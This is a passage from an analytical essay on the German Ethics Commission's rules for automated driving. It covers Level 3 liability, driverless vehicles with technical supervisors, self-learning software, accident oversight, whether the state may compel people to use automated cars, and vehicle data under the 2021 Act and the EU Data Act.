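If the driver has fallen asleep, rule 19 requires the car to reach a "safe condition" without her. Chapter 4 treats this as an exception for emergencies that leave no time for a handover. Section 1a does not include it among the six abilities a Level 3 system must have, but UN Regulation No. 157, the international standard for such systems, requires it of the Mercedes. The commission asked for a harmonized definition of a safe condition but did not provide one. A definition is needed because a car stopped in a motorway lane in heavy rain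 is still in danger, even if stopping was safer than driving on.

The log will settle many disputes over whether the system or the driver was responsible, because it shows whether the car crashed before any warning or after the driver ignored one. But the Act also obliges her to take over unasked when she notices, or ought to notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Although she may read her email, a court may still decide that she should have noticed the rain. The law also presumes that a driver was at fault until the driver proves otherwise. A log cannot show what she ought to have noticed, so the clear division of responsibility that rule 16 requires is missing in the cases where it matters most. A 2022 study by U. Steininger, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste summarize, named the driver's remaining liability as one reason Level 3 had not reached the market.

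Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 systems for about €6,000, but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and weak demand. Part of the cost comes from taking responsibility for the driving. The engineer Christoph Stiller told Knauth (2026), in *Autofahren der Zukunft*, that cameras alone do not make a car safe enough for that. Practically all manufacturers add radar and laser sensors from Level 3 upwards. Mercedes is now concentrating on an extended Level 2, and is introducing hands-free driving on motorways from the end of 2026. In a test, the car overtook by itself at up to 130 km/h while the driver's hands lay in his lap. The law is clear that a Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout and is always responsible, but a driver with so little to do may find that hard to remember.

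### Cars without a driver

The commission held the manufacturer and the operator accountable for driverless vehicles used as intended. In its bill for the 2021 Act, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government said it wanted to move these Level 4 vehicles from trials to regular operation and needed national rules because no harmonized international ones existed. According to Kizilirmak (2026) in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, a commercial service needs a vehicle permit, an approved area, registration and a passenger transport licence.

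The Act replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not steer and need not watch constantly. If a delivery van blocks the street and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops, sends data about the scene and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor may approve. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

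In this example the car has entered the Act's "minimal risk condition". It stops in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, taking account of the traffic, to give occupants, other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. Rule 19 lacks such a definition and covers only emergencies, whereas the Act also requires the stop when the car reaches the edge of its operating area, loses its radio link or could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Passengers can also trigger the stop.

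Keepers must maintain the car and check it every day before departure. Manufacturers must protect its electronics and radio links against attack and offer training to its operators. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the digital industry's association, objects to a full inspection every 90 days and to the compulsory test drive in the departure check, arguing that modern cars diagnose themselves continuously. The commission's own proposal for a safety check partly supports this. But self-diagnosis finds only the faults its designers thought of, which may not include a camera that has been knocked out of position but still delivers a sharp picture.

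The law presumes that a driver was at fault, but an injured person must prove that a technical supervisor was. Victims are still protected without that proof because the vehicle's keeper is liable in any case, and the keeper of a robotaxi will usually be the company that operates it. At this level of automation, the law comes close to the aim of rule 10.

No vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026, and the passenger services running late that year were trials with a safety driver or attendant on board. Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people in Hamburg can book rides with Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Autonomes Fahren in München* (2026) reports that Uber and Momenta have a trial in Munich. Kizilirmak writes that Google's sister company Waymo plans a commercial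 service there towards the end of 2027.

### Software that changes after approval

Rule 18 depends on the distinction the commission drew in chapter 11 between *learning* and *self-learning* systems. Engineers train a learning system during development, for example to recognise objects, and it does not change afterwards. A self-learning system keeps improving itself while people use the car. The rule permits self-learning where it makes driving safer and the system meets the safety requirements for vehicle control.

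The commission's discussion is stricter, saying that the law should keep self-learning systems separate from safety-critical functions as long as nobody can be sufficiently certain that they judge situations correctly. By the standards of 2017, this limited them to tasks such as adapting the controls to a driver's habits. The main difficulty is that each car learns from its own journeys. If one of two identical cars spends a year in Alpine villages and the other spends it in central Berlin, they no longer run the same software. A test of one then proves little about the other, and if the Berlin car makes a fatal mistake, it is hard to say who made the decision behind it.

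The boundary is unclear. The commission mentioned systems that adapt the vehicle's dynamics to its driver as an example of self-learning already on the road, and a car's handling surely affects safety.

A manufacturer can satisfy both rule 18 and rule 11, which requires constant improvement, although the two may also seem to conflict. It can collect data on difficult situations from its cars, retrain the software centrally, test the result and send the same version to every car. The cars then improve but keep running the same software, so inspectors have a definite version to examine.

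In Germany the dispute has moved to software updates. The 2022 ordinance has an approval procedure for automated functions that a manufacturer builds into a car and activates later. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the association of German transport companies (VDV) complained in 2025 that updates were still meeting with reservations in pilot projects. The VDV argued that an update that only adds comfort must not lead to a new assessment of the whole system. That is sensible as long as somebody other than the manufacturer can check that the update only adds comfort. Software that finds more convenient pick-up points might be classed as a comfort update, but it also changes where the car stops and which cyclists have to swerve around it.

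The new EU directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself simply by saying that the car learned the error on its own.

### Who learns from the crashes

Three rules call for public or neutral bodies. Rule 8 suggests an independent federal agency, either to investigate accidents involving automated vehicles or to oversee their safety more broadly. Since nobody can settle dilemmas in advance, the agency would systematically evaluate the lessons of real cases. Under rule 12, guidance for using and programming automated vehicles should be public, as transparent as possible, and reviewed by an independent expert body. Rule 18 recommends a central scenario catalogue kept by a neutral body.

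The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, now does part of this work. It grants operating permits and has approved about 250 test vehicles, and the 2022 ordinance provides for market surveillance. But an agency that approved a system has some interest in finding that the system was sound. In aviation, Germany has separate federal offices for licensing and accident investigation, and rule 8 suggests the same separation for automated driving.

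One expert raised a related objection to the 2021 bill in a statement published by the Deutscher Bundestag. The expert wanted a neutral body that could demand an update, have a function deactivated or have the responsible authority revoke a permit, but found no such provision in the draft. Human drivers face similar measures, since they collect penalty points and may have to retrain or surrender their licence. The 2022 ordinance gives the power to withdraw permits to the state, not to a neutral body.

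A guide that the transport ministry published in 2024 comes closest to the guidance rule 12 calls for. It recommends criteria that German state authorities can use to judge whether an operating area is suitable. The guide is public, as the rule requires, but it covers where cars may drive, not how manufacturers program them.

The federal government promised a scenario catalogue in 2017. Manufacturers would report the situations their cars misjudged, and the keeper of the catalogue would turn them into standards and acceptance tests for everyone. If one company's cars fail to recognise a person carrying a large board, its competitors can test for the error before their own cars injure somebody. The commission was inconsistent about who should keep the catalogue. Rule 18 refers to a neutral body, one passage of chapter 11 refers to an independent public institution, and another refers to a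 "state-certified body", which could be a private company. The choice matters because manufacturers would be handing over evidence of their own failures, which competitors and claimants would like to see.

The commission also suggested filling the catalogue with cases in which a car misread its surroundings and the automated mode switched off as a result. These cases are useful, but they cover only errors that were noticed in time. If a car misidentifies a pedestrian as a lamp post and drives on without detecting the error, it produces no such entry. Those cases have to come from crash investigations, which is a good reason to follow the passage in chapter 11 under which the scenarios go to the independent agency of rule 8.

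## Freedom to drive, personal data and education

If automated cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, lawmakers will have to decide whether people may keep driving themselves. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving addressed this in rules 4 and 6. Under rule 4, laws should balance the greatest possible freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others. Under rule 6, introducing more highly automated systems, especially ones that prevent collisions, may be a social and ethical duty if it reduces harm. But the commission considers a legal duty to *use* fully automated cars questionable if it makes people submit to "technological imperatives" and treats them as a "mere network element".

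These two positions are compatible because they concern different people. A state may have a duty to license a proven collision-avoidance system, since holding it back would let people die needlessly. The state can license and even subsidise the system without forcing anyone to give up driving.

In rule 6 the commission also objected to "practical inescapability", where no law forces people to give up driving but they have little choice. In chapter 3 it mentioned "pay as you drive" insurance as a scheme that seems voluntary but can have this effect. If insurance cost €3,000 a year for a car with a human driver and €300 for an automated one, many people would stop driving. The federal government's promise that nobody would have to use an automated car does not clearly cover them.

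### The argument against compulsion

The argument begins in chapter 3 with the premise that autonomous people may make objectively unreasonable decisions. The commission's examples are driving more aggressively and exceeding the advisory speed limit, which is 130 km/h on German motorways. It inferred that the state should not impose inescapable rules on large parts of life for people's supposed good, or use technology to make deviant behaviour impossible.

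Chapter 5 adds that freedom to use a technology includes freedom not to use it. A duty to use automated cars would severely restrict people, and the commission counted the enjoyment of driving among the things they would lose. It concluded that a general gain in safety could not "solely" justify such a duty. The word "solely" leaves open other reasons and narrower duties, such as a ban on human drivers in one tunnel, which would restrict freedom much less than a ban on every road.

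In chapter 7 the commission discussed the loss of driving skills. Driving, like surgery, needs constant practice, so people who have been driven everywhere for twenty years may be legally free to drive but no longer able to, which makes their dependence hard to reverse. Losing a skill does not always mean losing freedom, though, and few people feel subjugated because they cannot handle a horse and cart. The loss of driving skills matters most while cars still hand control back, because a Level 3 driver who hardly ever drives must then take over in heavy rain.

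### The tired driver and the care robot

The remaining premise, in chapter 6, is that a warning differs from a command. A Level 2 car that warns a tired driver to rest prevents accidents and leaves the decision to the driver. A car could also be made not to start if the driver has not taken the required breaks after a long trip. The commission compared this to a care robot that forces patients to take their medication, supposedly for their own good, instead of just laying it out, as such robots do. In its view, patients must remain free to refuse the medication, and tired people to get into their cars. It considered commands that people have to obey incompatible with "the concept of the autonomous human being".

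Earlier in the same chapter, the commission took a milder position that is easier to defend. It wrote that such commands deserve a more critical view and might be a matter for parliament to weigh. If parliament may weigh them, some of them must be compatible with human autonomy.

The comparison with the robot is also weak on the most important point, the risk to other people. A patient who refuses a blood-pressure tablet mainly risks their own life, while an exhausted driver may hit an oncoming car. A closer comparison would be a patient with infectious tuberculosis, whom the German authorities may isolate.

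German criminal law already punishes people who endanger others by driving when they are too exhausted to do so safely. The dispute is therefore about whether the car should stop them from driving in the first place. Punishment comes too late to protect the victim, but a car that will not start could also prevent an urgent trip, such as taking a child to hospital. A lock that the driver can override in an emergency would stop many people from driving while tired and still leave the final decision to a person. Since July 2024, EU law has required new cars to alert drowsy drivers, but it has so far not required cars to refuse to start.

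### Danger to other people

The premise about unreasonable decisions fits someone who climbs without a rope better than an aggressive driver, who endangers people who had no say in the choice. Rule 4 does mention the safety of others, and in chapter 3 the commission wrote that there is "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and that a democratic process bound by fundamental rights must weigh the two. This is consistent with rule 2, which puts protecting people before usefulness, because the commission treated freedom as a right and not as something useful.

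The commission's answer is correct but incomplete. Someone who wants to ban human driving needs to show only that safety outweighs freedom in this case, as it already does with alcohol limits and eyesight tests, not that it always does. The commission's answer shows only that the ban needs an argument about how much safety it would add and how much freedom it would take away.

Suppose 10 million people still choose to drive. Each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of seriously injuring somebody outside the car, and an automated car would cut this to 1 in 200,000. Together the drivers seriously injure 500 people a year instead of 50. Each driver adds a risk to others of only about 1 in 22,000 per year, which is a weak reason to take away something they love. But across the country this adds up to 450 avoidable injuries a year, and a parliament could reasonably decide that this is too many.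 If automated cars were only slightly safer than human drivers, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

In its discussion of unavoidable accidents, the commission draws a comparison with compulsory vaccination that makes its position on compulsion harder to defend. Like compulsory vaccination, a duty to use automated cars might lower everyone's risk. The commission did not discuss this parallel, though it could have replied that a vaccination takes a minute, whereas the duty would apply to every journey for the rest of a person's life.

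### Sensors or a network

In chapter 9 the commission contrasted two kinds of automated car. One relies on its own cameras, sensors and stored information. The other also receives information from central servers, roadside equipment and other cars, which could warn it of traffic jams its own sensors cannot detect, such as one just over the brow of a hill.

A self-sufficient car can drive without transmitting its location, although it may still store its route and film the street. A central system that steers every car needs the location of each one. A server failure may affect every car that depends on the server, while a broken camera in a self-sufficient car affects only that car. However, a faulty software update can put the same error into all self-sufficient cars.

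Rule 13 leaves open whether central control of all cars, as in rail and air transport, will ever be possible and sensible. Under the rule, such control is objectionable if, and to the extent that, the system cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of their vehicles. The German original, which the federal government sent to parliament, is stricter because the system must rule out even the risk of either. Taken literally, this comes close to a ban, since the commission admitted in chapter 1 that nobody can completely rule out attacks. In chapter 8, the commission accepted society's vulnerability to system failure as long as the risk is low, which is a more practical standard for manipulation too.

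The commission was firmer on surveillance. It feared that people would lose the freedom to travel unobserved, and wrote that gains in convenience and road safety could not justify this. In chapter 3, by contrast, it had left the balance between safety and freedom to the democratic process. It proposed legal standards and "privacy by design", which means building data protection into the technology from the start.

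Under rule 14, automated driving is justifiable only to the extent that attacks and built-in weaknesses do not cause harm that lastingly shatters people's confidence in road transport. This requirement goes beyond a positive balance of risks. Suppose automated cars save 500 lives a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that hackers will make thousands of them accelerate at once and kill 5,000 people. On average the attacks would kill five people a year, so the balance would remain positive. The cars may still fail rule 14, because after one such day many people would refuse to get into them. Confidence is an awkward measure, however, because a harmless but spectacular hack may damage it more than a deadly fault that nobody notices.

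In chapter 8, the commission wanted manufacturers and the state to do much more for cyber security. The 2021 Act requires manufacturers to protect driverless vehicles against attack throughout development and operation, and to report any manipulation immediately. A manufacturer that neglects these duties may be liable for the damage, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS. A driverless car must also stop if it loses its radio link or an intruder gains access to the link. This rule protects each car, but a radio failure across a whole city could stop every robotaxi there within minutes, including those in front of an ambulance.

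### Who decides about the data

Rule 15 concerns data sovereignty, the right of vehicle keepers and users to decide whether others may receive and use their vehicle data. Businesses may build services on these data only within this limit. The German version gives the decision to keepers *or* users and adds "grundsätzlich" (in principle), which allows for exceptions. The English translation uses "and" and omits the qualification. Neither version settles what happens when a leasing company wants to sell the data and the driver does not.

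A decision counts as voluntary only if people have serious and practicable alternatives. A driver who must accept tracking or lose the navigation system has no real choice. The commission warned against repeating what happened with search engines and social networks, where access to personal data became normal simply because it was already common practice. It also stressed that data sovereignty includes the freedom to disclose data, so a driver may trade location data for cheaper insurance.

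Chapter 10 calls for privacy-friendly factory settings. A new car should not collect, process or use data that are irrelevant to controlling the vehicle until the driver actively allows it, unless the data are absolutely critical to safety. (The English version has "vehicle safety" in place of "vehicle control", which makes the exception nearly meaningless.)

Drivers cannot judge every exchange of data that a car needs to drive. The commission suggested basing these exchanges on statute instead of individual consent. The law might allow a car to drive itself only if it shares pseudonymised data about its condition with other vehicles and the infrastructure, with a code in place of the owner's identity. This protects people only partly, because the code is easy to connect with a name if the car travels every morning from the same house to the same office.

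Consent is harder to get from passers-by, because they have not bought the car or seen its settings, and nobody can ask each of them for permission at a junction. The commission wrote only that any consent they have to give needs "legally compliant approaches". In its 2017 action plan, the government promised to identify measures to protect people around the vehicle.

The table applies the commission's reasoning to four kinds of data.

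| Data | Likely treatment | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Brake status | The car may use it without asking, and a statute could require the car to share it | Inferred from the treatment of data needed for vehicle control |
| Location history | The car needs its present position, but storing past journeys requires the user's permission | Inferred from the factory settings and the defence of unobserved travel |
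| Driving style | Businesses may use it if the user remains free to decide | Stated in chapter 11 |
| Camera images of pedestrians | The car may analyse them to avoid a collision, but consent to other uses is unsolved | The permission is inferred; the problem of consent is stated in chapter 10 |

How the data is used matters as much as what kind of data it is. Brake status helps the car behind stop in time, but an insurer can use a year of brake data to work out how somebody drives.

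### The 2021 Act and the EU Data Act

The 2021 Act mainly covers data that the authorities and injured people need. Under section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, as published by Gesetze im Internet, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store thirteen kinds of data, including its position, speed, software version and any commands sent from outside, but not camera images. The keeper must store the data when the technical supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, when its operation is disrupted, and in accidents and near misses. The KBA may demand the data to monitor safety, and must delete them no later than three years after the vehicle goes out of service. People with a legal claim after a crash can also ask the keeper for the data they need.

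Lawyers have read the list of occasions differently. The BvD (2021), an association of data protection officers, warned that the draft did not make the list exhaustive, which would let manufacturers store data continuously and build profiles of owners' movements. CMS reads the law as allowing owners to store only certain data. The enacted text lacks the word "only", but the CMS reading fits better with the principle of data minimisation, which the commission wanted lawmakers to reconcile with road safety.

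Manufacturers must explain the privacy settings to the keeper in plain language and offer choices about how the car stores and transmits data. This wording comes from an amendment published by the Bundestag and is close to rule 15, except that it gives the choices only to the keeper. The government's bill assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future, though the consumer federation vzbv objected that the bill drew private keepers into the new rules unnecessarily. If a robotaxi narrowly avoids a crash while taking a woman to a clinic, it records her location, and the operator chooses the privacy settings.

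The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has applied since 12 September 2025, with further stages in September 2026 and September 2027. It covers connected products, including ordinary cars, and gives users access to the data their products generate. The Act defines a user as someone who owns the product, has a temporary contractual right to use it or receives a related digital service. A person who leases a car qualifies, but someone who buys a ride in a robotaxi probably does not.

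Before the sale, the seller must tell the buyer what data the car can generate, where it stores them and how to retrieve or erase them. Users can access the data for free, and companies may not design menus that manipulate users' choices. Users and companies may agree to restrict access where it would undermine the product's security and seriously endanger people. These provisions help meet rule 15's requirements for information and practicability, but they do not guarantee serious alternatives, because a buyer who dislikes one manufacturer's terms may find similar terms at every other.

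The European Commission's non-binding *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) explains which data are covered. They include brake pressure, brake-pad wear, location, trip summaries and raw camera images. The speed and acceleration data behind a driving score are also covered, but the score itself is not, because it is new information that the manufacturer has created from the raw data. A driver may therefore take her speed data to another company, but she is not entitled to see the score her own manufacturer gave her. Data that the car processes internally and deletes at once are also excluded.

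This last exclusion makes deletion attractive for privacy, but the European Commission encourages manufacturers to consider making speed and location retrievable, because independent repairers and other services need them. The German ethics commission wanted cars to avoid collecting unnecessary data by default. A car can satisfy both commissions if it collects such data only after the user asks for a service that needs them. Camera images are harder to handle, because the right of access belongs to the car's user, not to the pedestrians in the picture. EU data protection law prevails over the Data Act in a conflict, so owners cannot assume they are entitled to recordings of strangers.

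### Lessons and tests

Rule 20 makes the proper use of automated systems part of general digital education, and calls for driving schools to teach it and examiners to test it. One reason for the rule is that people must understand privacy settings to benefit from them. The report's discussion has no separate chapter on this rule, and the commission did not specify what learners should be able to do.

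The Road Traffic Act requires licence applicants to complete training and pass a theoretical and a practical test. They must know the traffic rules, the dangers of the road, how to drive economically and the technology they need to drive safely. These requirements do not mention automated driving, although the one on technology is broad enough to include it. The Act leaves the details of training to other legislation.

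Useful lessons would cover the Level 3 driver's duty to take over, with or without a warning. Learners could practise taking over in a simulator and learn why a Level 2 car that steers itself still needs their full attention. But lessons for beginners would not reach the millions of people who already have a licence, and one course at 17 will not preserve skills that, as the commission wrote in chapter 7, need constant practice.
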